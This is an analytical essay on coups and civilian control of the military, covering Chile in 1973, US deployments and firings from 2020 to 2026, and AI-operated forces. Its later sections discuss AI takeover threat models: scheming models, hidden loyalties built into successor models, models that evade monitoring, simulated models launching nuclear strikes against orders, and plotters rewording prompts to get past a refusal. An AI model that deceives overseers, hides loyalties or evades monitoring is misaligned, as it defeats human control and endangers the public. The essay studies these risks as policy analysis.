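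On 11 September all the armed services acted together. The chiefs of the navy and the national police remained loyal, but the plotters bypassed and replaced them. Air force planes attacked the transmitters of pro-government radio stations, though Allende still broadcast a farewell before he died in the palace. Pinochet ruled until 1990.

Most officers probably did not change their basic beliefs about civilian rule in the 74 days between the failed attempt and the successful coup, but different men now commanded them. In June, an officer could expect the army's chief to oppose a coup and other regiments to follow him. By September, the chief and the commanders in the capital supported one, so staying loyal to the government now risked a civil war. This fits Singh's account well, although inflation and strikes had also worsened, and the deputies' vote had given the plotters a justification.

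The norm also had one exception. Schneider had told his generals in July 1970 that the armed forces would be free to act if the powers of the state abandoned legality, because they owed their loyalty to the permanent nation and not to a temporary state. MacArthur had reasoned similarly in 1951. An officer who accepted this exception could join the coup in September 1973 and believe that he was still following Schneider, since a majority of the deputies had told him that the president was breaking the law.

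Yekple and Mitkov report that 66 per cent of people surveyed in 39 African countries reject military rule, but 54 per cent would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. American officers swear to defend the Constitution, not the president. The Conversation suggests that it might become unclear where their first duty lies if a president clearly subverted the Constitution and Congress could not or would not impeach him. Such an oath can justify refusing an unlawful order, but Chile's officers used a similar idea to justify the much larger step of removing a government. The wording of an oath cannot prevent officers from taking that step.

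Chile also had no equivalent of the American states. About a third of its people lived in and around Santiago, and no provincial governor had troops of his own. The police who guarded the palace withdrew during the morning of the coup, and once the plotters held the capital, loyal officers elsewhere had no other government to obey.

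## Presidents, generals and troops at home, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 Americans have worried more about a president using an obedient army against his opponents, as the Stuart kings did, than about officers using the army to remove a president, as Chile's did. American officers obeyed Donald Trump when he sent troops into several cities, dismissed many senior officers and paid soldiers although Congress had not funded their pay.

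### Lafayette Square and the 2020 election

On 1 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump said he would send in the military if governors did not restore order. That evening federal police, with National Guard soldiers nearby, drove a largely peaceful crowd out of Lafayette Square, beside the White House. Trump then walked across the square to pose for photographs at a church. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accompanied him in combat uniform. The Interior Department's inspector general later found that the Park Police had cleared the square to put up a fence, and had planned to do so before they knew of Trump's walk.

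Trump was considering invoking the Insurrection Act, a group of old laws that let a president use troops at home when rebellion or violence prevents the enforcement of the law. About 1,600 regular soldiers waited at bases near the capital but never entered it. On 3 June Defence Secretary Mark Esper said publicly that he opposed invoking the act, and on 11 June Milley apologised for joining the walk. Trump did not give the order, so no officer had to decide whether to refuse it. He dismissed Esper six days after the November election.

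In December 2020 Michael Flynn, a retired general and former adviser to Trump, suggested using the military to rerun the election in states Trump had lost. The army's civilian secretary and its chief of staff replied that the military had no role in deciding an election. When a crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Congress depended on the Pentagon for protection, as it had depended on Pennsylvania in 1783. More than three hours passed between the Capitol Police chief's call for help and the arrival of the D.C. National Guard. Senior officials had restricted the Guard's use, partly because of the criticism they had received the previous June.

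On 12 January the Joint Chiefs sent the whole force a message that called the riot a direct assault on Congress and the constitutional process, and stated that Joe Biden would become commander-in-chief on 20 January. Every officer now knew whom to obey from that date, and knew that the others had read the same message, which would have made it harder to organise a refusal to recognise Biden. But the chiefs wrote after Congress had certified the result, so they were following a civilian decision. Trump had also never ordered the military to keep him in office, so its conduct is weak evidence that it would refuse to take part in a self-coup, though good evidence that it would not volunteer for one.

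Milley also showed how a general who tries to restrain a president can endanger civilian control. According to the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he told officers on 8 January to involve him in any order to launch nuclear weapons. He said he was only confirming existing procedure, but critics thought he was giving himself a veto. Schake writes that Milley's choices strengthened the public's impression that military leaders were taking sides.

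### How many generals went, and why

In February 2025, a month into his second term, Trump dismissed Milley's successor, General Charles Q. Brown. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the navy and announced that he was replacing the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, saying he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. The Senate confirmed Brown's replacement, Dan Caine, although he had held none of the posts that the law normally requires. By September 2026 Trump and Hegseth had fired or pushed out more than two dozen military leaders. According to PBS News' *Hegseth delivers State of the Force address* (2026), they included General Randy George, the army's chief of staff, and the only two women who were four-star officers.

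Hegseth was also cutting the number of senior posts, and his figures are hard to verify. OPB's *Hegseth's plan to cut senior military jobs* (2025) gives a baseline of 44 authorised four-star posts and more than 800 for generals and admirals of lower rank. Hegseth's 2025 plan would have eliminated about nine of the first group and 80 of the second, or roughly a tenth of the total. On 30 September 2026 he said the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals through firings or cuts to posts, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department* (2026). But Toropin, Finley and Kinnard (2026), in *Hegseth confirms cuts in State of the military forces address*, describe 20 per cent as a target for 1 January 2027, and Prior (2026), in *Pete Hegseth Claims Sweeping Military Transformation In Divisive "State Of The Force*, reports that he claimed only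 10 per cent so far. Two months later his office and the services would not say whether they were meeting the target, as Myers (2026) reported in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*

Cutting a fifth of 800 posts means cutting 160, so the firings that reporters have identified can account for only a small part of the total. Congress sets the number of posts by law, but Toropin and colleagues point out that the administration can leave posts empty by not submitting replacements. Although the Senate can reject a nominee, it has no power to make the president choose one.

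Hegseth has a reasonable case for fewer generals. His memorandum, quoted in Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025), called for removing "redundant force structure". According to Air University's *This Week in DOD*, he said that he had planned the cuts with the Joint Chiefs and that the cuts were not a punishment. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the proportion of generals and admirals rose by 31 per cent between 1965 and 2023. Defenders of the larger number reply that modern operations need more coordination between services and allies, and that automated weapons may need fewer personnel. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, thought trimming the top ranks might have some merit but wanted to see the reasoning.

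That case does not explain why particular people were dismissed. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, complained that Hegseth had ended dozens of careers and "refused to explain why". Many of the most prominent dismissals involved Black or female officers with strong evaluations, according to Prior. Critics suspected a test of political loyalty, while Hegseth says he is building a colour-blind force based on merit. Without published reasons, neither outsiders nor other officers can tell who is right, and those officers may conclude that unwelcome advice will end their careers. The loss of the senior lawyers probably adds most to the risk of a self-coup, because an officer who doubts an order will ask a lawyer about it.

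### Soldiers in American cities

In June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration arrests, Trump took command of California's National Guard over the governor's objection. No president had called up a state's Guard without its governor's request since 1965. Trump also sent about 700 Marines. The table shows the situation in the main cities at the end of 2025.

| City | Troops | State or local leaders | Courts |
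|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | About 4,000 California Guard, 700 Marines | Governor objected | A trial judge ruled against the deployment, but an appeals court let it continue for months |
| Washington | More than 2,000 Guard, from the city and several states | Mayor has no command of the city's Guard | A trial judge ruled against it, but an appeals court let it continue |
| Memphis | Tennessee Guard | Governor agreed, county mayor objected | A state judge ruled against it, but it continued during the appeal |
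| Portland | 200 Oregon Guard | Governor objected | A trial judge blocked it |
| Chicago | 300 Illinois Guard, and others from Texas | Governor objected | A trial judge blocked it, and the Supreme Court agreed |

The administration's two main policy arguments for the deployments were that violent protesters were stopping federal officers from enforcing immigration law, and that local leaders could not or would not control crime. In the Chicago case, according to California Insider's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump's Deployment of National Guard to Chicago*, the administration said that officers had been "obstructed, threatened, and assaulted" and that frequent protests at a detention centre in Broadview had damaged federal property. In Washington, it declared a crime emergency and disputed police figures that showed violent crime falling.

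Opponents said the police could handle the protests, and that Trump was using soldiers to intimidate cities that voted against him. Schake calls the civic emergency a "false premise". She also blames Congress for giving up its powers to the president, and governors who lent their Guard units for partisan purposes. The governors' cooperation weakens the protection that state forces are supposed to provide, because it lets one state's soldiers police another's citizens.

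### Trump v. Illinois

Trump relied on a statute that lets a president call up the Guard when he cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces". The administration read that term as civilian federal agencies, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to HSToday's *Supreme Court Blocks National Guard Deployment to Chicago*, which would let Trump call up soldiers once protesters had overwhelmed the agents. It argued that courts should defer to the president's judgment of an emergency. Trump also claimed that the protests amounted to a rebellion or the danger of one, but two lower courts rejected this, as GBH (2025) reported.

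In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the regular military. Trump would therefore have to show that even regular soldiers could not enforce the law, and he could hardly show this unless the law allowed them to enforce it. The Posse Comitatus Act, which southern Democrats pushed through in 1878 to keep soldiers from protecting Black voters, generally bars the military from law enforcement, and Trump had not invoked any statute that provides an exception.

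The government replied that a president has inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings, and that doing so does not break the 1878 act because it is not law enforcement. The majority answered that if protecting buildings is not executing the laws, the government cannot justify calling up the Guard for that purpose under a statute about being unable to execute the laws.

Samuel Alito, one of the three dissenters, objected that the majority had relied on an argument Illinois had not made, and argued that federal officers needed protection from potentially lethal attacks. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds but warned that presidents might now send regular troops instead of the Guard. HULR's *Trump v. Illinois* notes that the majority called its conclusions "tentative".

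Trump withdrew the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and promised to return "perhaps in a much different and stronger form". According to Just Security, he could still send regular troops by claiming inherent authority, or invoke the Insurrection Act, though the court's reasoning creates obstacles to both.

The case is the best recent evidence for divided control. A governor who couldn't stop the president himself went to court, judges ruled against the president, and the president complied. The trial judge in Chicago acted within five days of the call-up, which is fast for a constitutional check, but in Los Angeles soldiers stayed on the streets for months while judges disagreed. The ruling also makes the Guard a slightly better counterweight to the president, since he now needs a stronger reason to take command of it.

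### Election day, November 2026

A federal law from 1865 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to station troops or other armed federal personnel at a polling place unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. Trump still declined to rule out sending the Guard, saying he would "do anything necessary to make sure we have honest elections" (News From The States, *Election experts see few legal options for Trump to meddle*, 2026). Senate Democrats rehearsed their response to armed federal personnel near the polls (Goba, *Democrats Mobilize Over Fears Trump Will Deploy Troops to Polls*, 2026). In September the homeland security secretary said that immigration agents could serve warrants at polling places, and Denver sued.

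The federal intervention that election officials had prepared for in the midterms never came, according to Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*. The Republicans lost decisively, and no major national or statewide Republican had disputed the results by the end of the night. Huseman adds that officials do not know whether their preparations deterred anything, and the large margins left little to dispute. The election therefore shows very little about what soldiers would have done if ordered to guard or seize ballots in a close race.

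### Paying the troops during the 2025 shutdown

Congress failed to pass funding laws by 1 October 2025, and much of the government closed for 43 days. Soldiers had to keep working. In a similar dispute in 2013, Congress had passed a special law to pay them. This time Trump ordered Hegseth to use whatever money was available. Their next pay was due on 15 October, and the Pentagon found about $8 billion in unspent research funds and made that payment. For the payday at the end of the month, it used about $5.3 billion from research, weapons purchases and a housing fund that Congress had created that summer. A private donor, Timothy Mellon, gave $130 million, or about $100 for each service member.

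Under federal law, officials may spend an appropriation only on the purpose for which Congress made it. Trump ordered the Pentagon to draw on money with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay. The administration could argue that Congress had already voted this money to the military, and that soldiers should not suffer because politicians disagreed. Critics replied that Congress had voted it for other purposes, including research. The critics have the stronger legal argument, at least on the research money, but almost nobody had both the legal standing and the desire to sue to stop soldiers from being paid.

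In 1877 Rutherford Hayes accepted that he could not pay the army without Congress, and the troops waited months for their pay. In 2025 Trump and his officials looked for other money instead. This removes part of the funding explanation, which relies on officials refusing to pay the army when Congress has not voted the money. A future Congress that withholds pay to restrain a president now has to expect officials to look for money elsewhere.

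But Trump still depended on Congress, because he was spending money it had appropriated, and that money was limited. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the troops would miss their pay in mid-November, but the shutdown ended just before then. A president could keep paying troops this way only as long as other accounts held enough unspent money. Congress usually votes more each year to develop and buy equipment than to pay troops, and much of the equipment money remains available for more than a year. Attorneys general have long held that the Constitution's two-year limit does not cover money for weapons. The 2025 law that created the housing fund made about $150 billion available to the military until 2029. If presidents can use such money for wages, the two-year limit will restrain them much less than Hamilton promised.

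### When a soldier must refuse

American military law requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders, but it presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys does so at his own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can usually plead obedience as a defence, unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley used that defence after his men killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him.

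| | A judge later finds the order lawful | A judge later finds it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier obeys | No offence | Usually excused, unless the illegality was obvious |
| Soldier refuses | Up to five years in prison, or death in wartime | No offence, though his career may be over |

These rules give a doubtful soldier a strong reason to obey. If he is 80 per cent sure that an order is illegal, he still has a one in five chance of conviction if he refuses, while obeying carries almost no legal risk as long as the order's legality is arguable. He may have minutes to decide and no lawyer to ask. A sincere belief that the order is illegal doesn't protect him. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia because he thought the order unconstitutional. The military judge ruled that it was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

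The rule works best against orders to commit atrocities. Someone planning a self-coup would need soldiers to close a road, guard a warehouse of ballots or escort an official to an office, and any of these orders might be lawful in other circumstances. A Marine who refused to go to Los Angeles in June 2025 would have risked imprisonment over a legal question that federal judges were still disputing that autumn.

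The military might obey even an order that seems obviously illegal. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. On 2 September 2025 American forces struck a boat that the administration said was carrying drugs, and the operation's commanders then carried out a second strike that killed two survivors. The administration said the second strike was lawful and meant to sink the boat. Many experts in the law of war disagreed.

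In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies told troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. This was already the law, but Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by death". Hegseth argued that it undermined discipline because it encouraged troops to doubt their orders without naming an illegal one. He censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and tried to reduce his retired rank, but a federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026.

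### The unprincipled principal

Schake thinks the American military easily passes her two tests: whether the president can fire its leaders and whether it will carry out policies it dislikes. Events in 2025 and 2026 support her view, because generals left quietly when Trump dismissed them and troops went where he sent them.

A president planning a self-coup would need the military to pass both tests, so that he could remove the officers most likely to object and count on the rest to obey. Schake sees this danger and uses the philosopher Pauline Shanks-Kaurin's phrase "unprincipled principal" for a president who abuses his authority over the military. Agency theory is usually concerned with the opposite problem, how an honest superior can control a wayward subordinate.

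She answers that the military should stay out of politics and civilians should do their part. She calls relying on the military alone "unfair and likely to be insufficient." *Who Checks the President?* (Rasmussen and Kwan, 2026) goes further and assigns the task of checking contentious policies to elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military. If officers could block policies they thought dangerous, unelected generals could overrule an elected president. MacArthur and the officers who overthrew Allende also thought they were protecting their countries.

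Others want officers to refuse orders more readily. Andrew Milburn, a Marine lieutenant colonel, argued in 2010 that an officer must sometimes disobey even a legal order, if it is immoral or would seriously harm the institution or the country. On this view, civilian checks are too slow when troops are already moving, and a president may control the party that leads Congress. Refusal is also much less dangerous than a coup, because an officer who declines to act does not seize power.

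Milburn's rule is too broad, because it would let an officer veto a policy he merely thought disastrous. But Rasmussen and Kwan's division of labour works only if the civilian checks still function. In 2025 the courts still acted as a check, but Congress mostly did not use its powers. The hardest case would be a president who ignored a final court ruling and ordered troops to enforce his own view. Officers could not leave that decision to civilians, because either obeying or refusing would help decide who governed. They could refuse without judging the president's policies, on the narrow ground that a court had already declared the order unlawful. Emory similarly relied on a statute in 1868.

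The norm of obedience is a much better defence against a general than against a president. A general who wanted to seize power would have to persuade thousands of people to break a habit the services have taught them since they enlisted. A president who wanted to keep power unlawfully could rely on that habit as long as his orders looked arguably legal, and he could make refusal less likely by choosing who gave the legal advice.

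## Norms and citizen-soldiers when AI replaces the soldiers

A president who wanted to keep power unlawfully could count on American soldiers' habit of obedience, but he would still need thousands of them to act. Any of them might hesitate, call a reporter or stay in barracks. An AI-operated force would need far fewer people, perhaps almost none below the top. Whether anything would replace the soldiers' ability to refuse depends on how developers train the systems and who decides which orders the systems may refuse.

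### How close such a force is

No country yet has a force in which AI systems do most of the work of soldiers and staff. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks to soldiers. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The U.S. military has also used AI in the conflict with Iran but says people make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

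Two large steps remain before AI could replace soldiers: machines would have to do infantry work such as holding a street or searching a building, and commanders would have to let them use force without a person approving each attack. Staff work will probably change first, because planning and passing on orders don't require robots. An army with an AI staff and human troops would lack the staff officers who might notice that a dozen ordinary orders add up to the capture of the capital, but its soldiers could still refuse to carry them out.

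### Three dangers

An AI-operated force might have a singular loyalty, meaning that it would obey one person or small group above the law and other authorities. A president with such a force would pose the danger the founders saw in the Stuart kings, with troops who never hesitate.

A company executive, an official or a foreign government could have an AI-operated force trained to seem loyal to the state while secretly serving them. The closest American precedent is James Wilkinson, who took Spanish money while he was the army's senior officer. A single altered model could reach further than one disloyal officer, because it could control every machine in the force.

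The systems might also act on aims that nobody meant to give them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls AI systems "scheming" if they pursue such aims covertly and strategically. Such systems would resemble the army with its own ambitions that Brutus feared, but a seizure of power by machines would not fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which requires plotters from inside the state apparatus.

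Training an AI system to obey its commander without question should, if it works, make the system less likely to pursue aims of its own, but it would also produce the army a lawless president would want. Hidden loyalties require inspection instead, because a system with one would behave well until its real master called on it.

### The argument that coups will need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest statement of the risk in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. They argue that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This is close to Singh's account of a coup as a coordination game.

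Sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of these people. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human followers, but developers could train loyalty to one person into a machine. That person would not have to recruit anyone, so a coup could happen even in a country where no officer would consider joining one. The army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stood aside.

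Forethought also explains how a democracy might build such a force without intending to. In its scenario, officials hurry to buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state, as the lawful commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at that point. Other routes to a coup include hacking the machines or secretly building a private force.

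Once in power, the new ruler would be unusually hard to remove. Ten million French workers stopped work for an hour during the Algiers putsch, but a strike would put little pressure on a ruler whose machines could do the strikers' jobs. He could also replace the allies who helped him, so he would no longer have to fear them as most dictators fear their generals.

The historical part of this argument is mostly right, but coups already need fewer active participants than it suggests. In 1967, a Ghanaian lieutenant briefly took key points in the capital with about 120 men. Plotters do need large numbers of people to go along afterwards. In a partly automated army, the human units would still have to decide whether to resist. The machines would affect that decision, because a commander who knew the plotter's forces were certain to fight would think other commanders more likely to give way.

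### Would armies or plotters trust the machines?

Armies may be slow to hand over command to AI. Forethought accepts that they will be cautious but expects competition between countries to overcome their caution. Recent American evidence suggests haste, at least in buying AI. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. But buying AI is very different from letting it command troops, and officers whose careers depend on commanding people have reasons to resist handing over command.

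The order in which forces are automated may matter more than the pace. Robots that guard government buildings in Washington would be more useful to a coup plotter than a fleet of robotic submarines.

Another objection is that no sensible plotter would stake his life on such systems. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors can identify a nuclear missile by measuring its radiation, but have no comparable way to establish what an AI system will do. They describe simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one experiment, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later one with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are old now and newer ones may behave differently, but a plotter would have to find out whether they do before he acted.

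A plotter with private access to a model could order a copy of it to storm Congress in a simulation and see whether it obeyed. A general with human officers cannot safely run such a test, because asking his colonels whether they would storm Congress would reveal his plans. However, some current models can recognise tests and evade monitoring, so the simulation might mislead the plotter.

Distrust would therefore deter a cautious plotter more than a desperate one. It also applies to the systems' safeguards, since no one can rely on a force to refuse an unlawful order while unsure whether it would obey one. Forethought considers a case in which a plotter stages a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power from him.

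The best reason for optimism, which Forethought concedes, is that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default and that there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law. Whether that pressure succeeds depends partly on how much of the old protection came from what soldiers had been taught rather than from their being human.

### What would replace the citizen-soldier?

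Of the restraints in the citizen-soldier explanation, ties to the public are the one that machines most obviously lack. An AI system has no family or farm to return to. But these ties have not always restrained human soldiers. They did not stop recruits from besieging Congress in 1783 or regulars from gassing veterans in 1932. The conscripts in Algeria did help to defeat a coup, but partly because they wanted to go home, and a machine with no preference about where it is stationed would not have that motive.

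Replacing soldiers with AI could also remove the defenders' reluctance to fire on fellow soldiers. In 1961, even the troops loyal to de Gaulle would not fire on the rebels. With an AI-operated force, whichever side controlled the machines, the government or the plotters, might win quickly, and neither side would have the hesitation that has made many coups nearly bloodless.

For some time, the people who repair, fuel, arm and connect the machines would be the nearest substitute for conscripts. They could withhold their work as the conscripts in Algeria did, but there would be far fewer of them, so a plotter could screen them more easily. They would also lose their influence if machines could do that work.

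Draftees who leave after two years have little time to become attached to a commander, and an AI model may not become attached to one at all. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude models do not change while the Pentagon uses them, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one. Unless its operators added a lasting memory, such a model could not grow devoted to a victorious general as Caesar's legions did. That should reduce the danger that a general could use his troops' affection to seize power.

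But turnover among human soldiers also brings in recruits shaped by thousands of different families, schools and churches. A single developer trains each new AI model, and may increasingly rely on older models to help. Forethought warns that an executive could order AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to theirs. Replacing the models would then preserve the kind of loyalty that turnover among soldiers tends to break.

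Voters with a son or daughter in danger have a personal reason to ask where the army is and what it is doing, and their questions help keep it in check. If machines did the fighting, no voter would have a child in danger, and fewer people would have a personal reason to ask. Most of this protection has already gone, since so few Americans now serve. But soldiers still tell their families, journalists and members of Congress what they have seen, and machines would do this only if someone had designed them to.

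### Teaching a norm to a model

An officer learns to respect civilian authority over many years, from teachers, colleagues, examples such as Washington at Newburgh, and the knowledge of what happens to officers who defy it. A developer first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, then trains it further to behave in particular ways. Both kinds of training rely partly on stories and worked cases, and both military teachers and AI developers have to judge their success mainly from behaviour.

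Norms can change much faster in an AI-operated force than in a human officer corps. A president can dismiss two dozen generals in a year and a half, but he can't give the remaining officers new beliefs about the Constitution. Someone who controlled an AI model's training might change the conduct of an entire force with the model's next version.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models, a document it uses in training that explains how Claude should act and why. In it, Anthropic argues that seizures of power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that replacing those people with AI might remove a check. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

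The constitution also generally puts safety ahead of Claude's other aims, so Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight. It may refuse to help, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. This avoids the exception that Chile's officers used to justify their coup, because a system that may only refuse has no permission to take control. But a president who controlled the training could have the model retrained to stop refusing, and a model that followed the constitution would not resist. Anthropic also wrote the document for general-access models, so a specialised military model might follow other rules.

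In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose basing refusal on law rather than on a company's document. They argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their users only within the law and refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Otherwise, they argue, the agents would be "AI henchmen" that do whatever their employer wants. Since an AI agent is not a legal person, they suggest that the law impose duties on it directly.

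A rule that AI systems must follow the law would have the same weakness as a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. An order to close a road or guard a warehouse of ballots might be lawful even if it were part of a plan to seize power, and each system might see only a small part of that plan. Forethought asks what an AI system should do when the authorities disagree about the law in a constitutional crisis, and warns that leaders could use AI to write persuasive legal justifications. Judges disagreed for months about the legality of using soldiers in Los Angeles in 2025, so a law-following system would have had no settled answer to apply. A narrower rule, that the system must refuse orders a final court ruling has forbidden, would miss many abuses but be easier to apply.

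Training does not guarantee that a model will follow a norm. Language models can act against their developers' goals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this risk is greater when a model acts with little or no human supervision, as a fighting machine often would. A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment with twelve newer models in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

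An order to help overthrow a government would also be very different from ordinary use, and it might come only once. A norm against coups does little good unless the model applies it in a situation it has never encountered. Explaining the reasons for a rule, as Anthropic's constitution tries to do, may help the model do this, much as officers learn from studying past crises. But developers could not be sure that the explanation had worked until a real order came.

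AI agents might also abandon a norm if they saw others abandon it. In a coup, each participant watches what the others do, so testing one model alone would reveal little about what it would do once the machines around it had started to obey the coup's leaders.

### Would punishment deter a model?

In Feaver's model, an officer obeys when the expected punishment outweighs the gain from disobeying. An AI system has no pension, rank or freedom to lose, so it is hard to say what would punish it. If the system loses nothing when punished, raising the chance of punishment from 10 to 90 per cent makes no difference, and it will obey only if it has nothing to gain from disobeying.

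A system that pursued aims of its own might treat retraining or deletion as a loss, because either would stop it from achieving those aims. Threats would therefore work best on a system that already has the kind of aims people should worry about, and such a system would also have a reason to avoid detection. Punishing one copy may not count as a loss if a thousand others keep running.

Monitoring the systems would still be useful because developers could use evidence of disobedience to correct a model or take it out of service, even if the model did not fear punishment. People could still be punished, including the president, the commanders and the engineers who train the systems. With fewer people involved, investigators might find the culprits more easily, but there would also be fewer people who might back out for fear of punishment.

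### A hundred soldiers or a hundred copies

Suppose a plotter gives an unlawful order to 100 soldiers, each of whom independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the same order goes to 100 copies of one model that always decide alike, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 95 per cent.

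| Force | Chance that none refuses | Chance that ten or fewer refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 soldiers, each 5% likely to refuse | 0.6% | 98.9% |
| 100 copies, 5% likely to refuse together | 95% | 95% |
| 100 copies, 99% likely to refuse together | 1% | 1% |

Independent soldiers will almost certainly give warning, but the warning may not be enough, because on average only five of the hundred refuse (last column). The soldiers are an excellent check if one refusal exposes the plot or encourages others to refuse, but a poor one if the plotter can arrest the five and carry on with the other 95.

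Copies of the same model tend to make the same decision, which makes an unreliable model dangerous but a reliable one a stronger check than human soldiers. If the model is 99 per cent likely to refuse to join a coup, then 99 per cent of the time the plotter has no force at all. A plotter refused by some soldiers can look for more willing units, as the generals in Algiers did when they relied on a paratroop regiment, but asking another copy that reasons in the same way is useless.

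A plotter whose order is refused can reword it and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the model, a hundred attempts would give him a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A general who tried this with his officers would be reported and arrested long before his hundredth attempt. The model's refusals therefore need to reach someone outside the plotter's control, or he can keep trying in private. He might also try to replace the model, and if he succeeds, a force that depends on one model's good character has no other safeguard.

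Real soldiers and models both fall between these extremes. Soldiers influence one another, and copies of a model may act differently because they have different information. But copies could predict each other much better than officers can. In the earlier example of two commanders, each gained 3 if both stayed loyal and 2 if both joined the coup, and a radio broadcast could frighten them into joining. Two copies that knew they would choose alike could ignore the broadcast and choose the outcome with the higher value. They would stay loyal in this example, but they would join the coup if the values were reversed.

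### Who decides what an AI may refuse?

The United States had its first serious dispute over this question in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had given the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses".

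Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

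Hegseth's complaint deserves to be taken seriously. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". According to Lawfare, the government also feared hidden restrictions that reflected the company's own morality. Nobody elected Amodei, and the objection to letting officers block lawful policies they think disastrous applies to executives too. But a supplier can ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

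Anthropic's contractual limits on the Pentagon's use of its model would not have stopped a coup. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. A president willing to break the law would hardly be deterred by a contract. A norm trained into the model would be a different kind of barrier because it would affect how the model itself behaves.

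The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and set aside one of the two designations. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

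The appeals court's reasoning extends beyond contracts. When Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a defence secretary might treat a model trained to refuse unlawful orders as a security risk. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but the secretary would claim that his orders were lawful. The judges did not decide such a case. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

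On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

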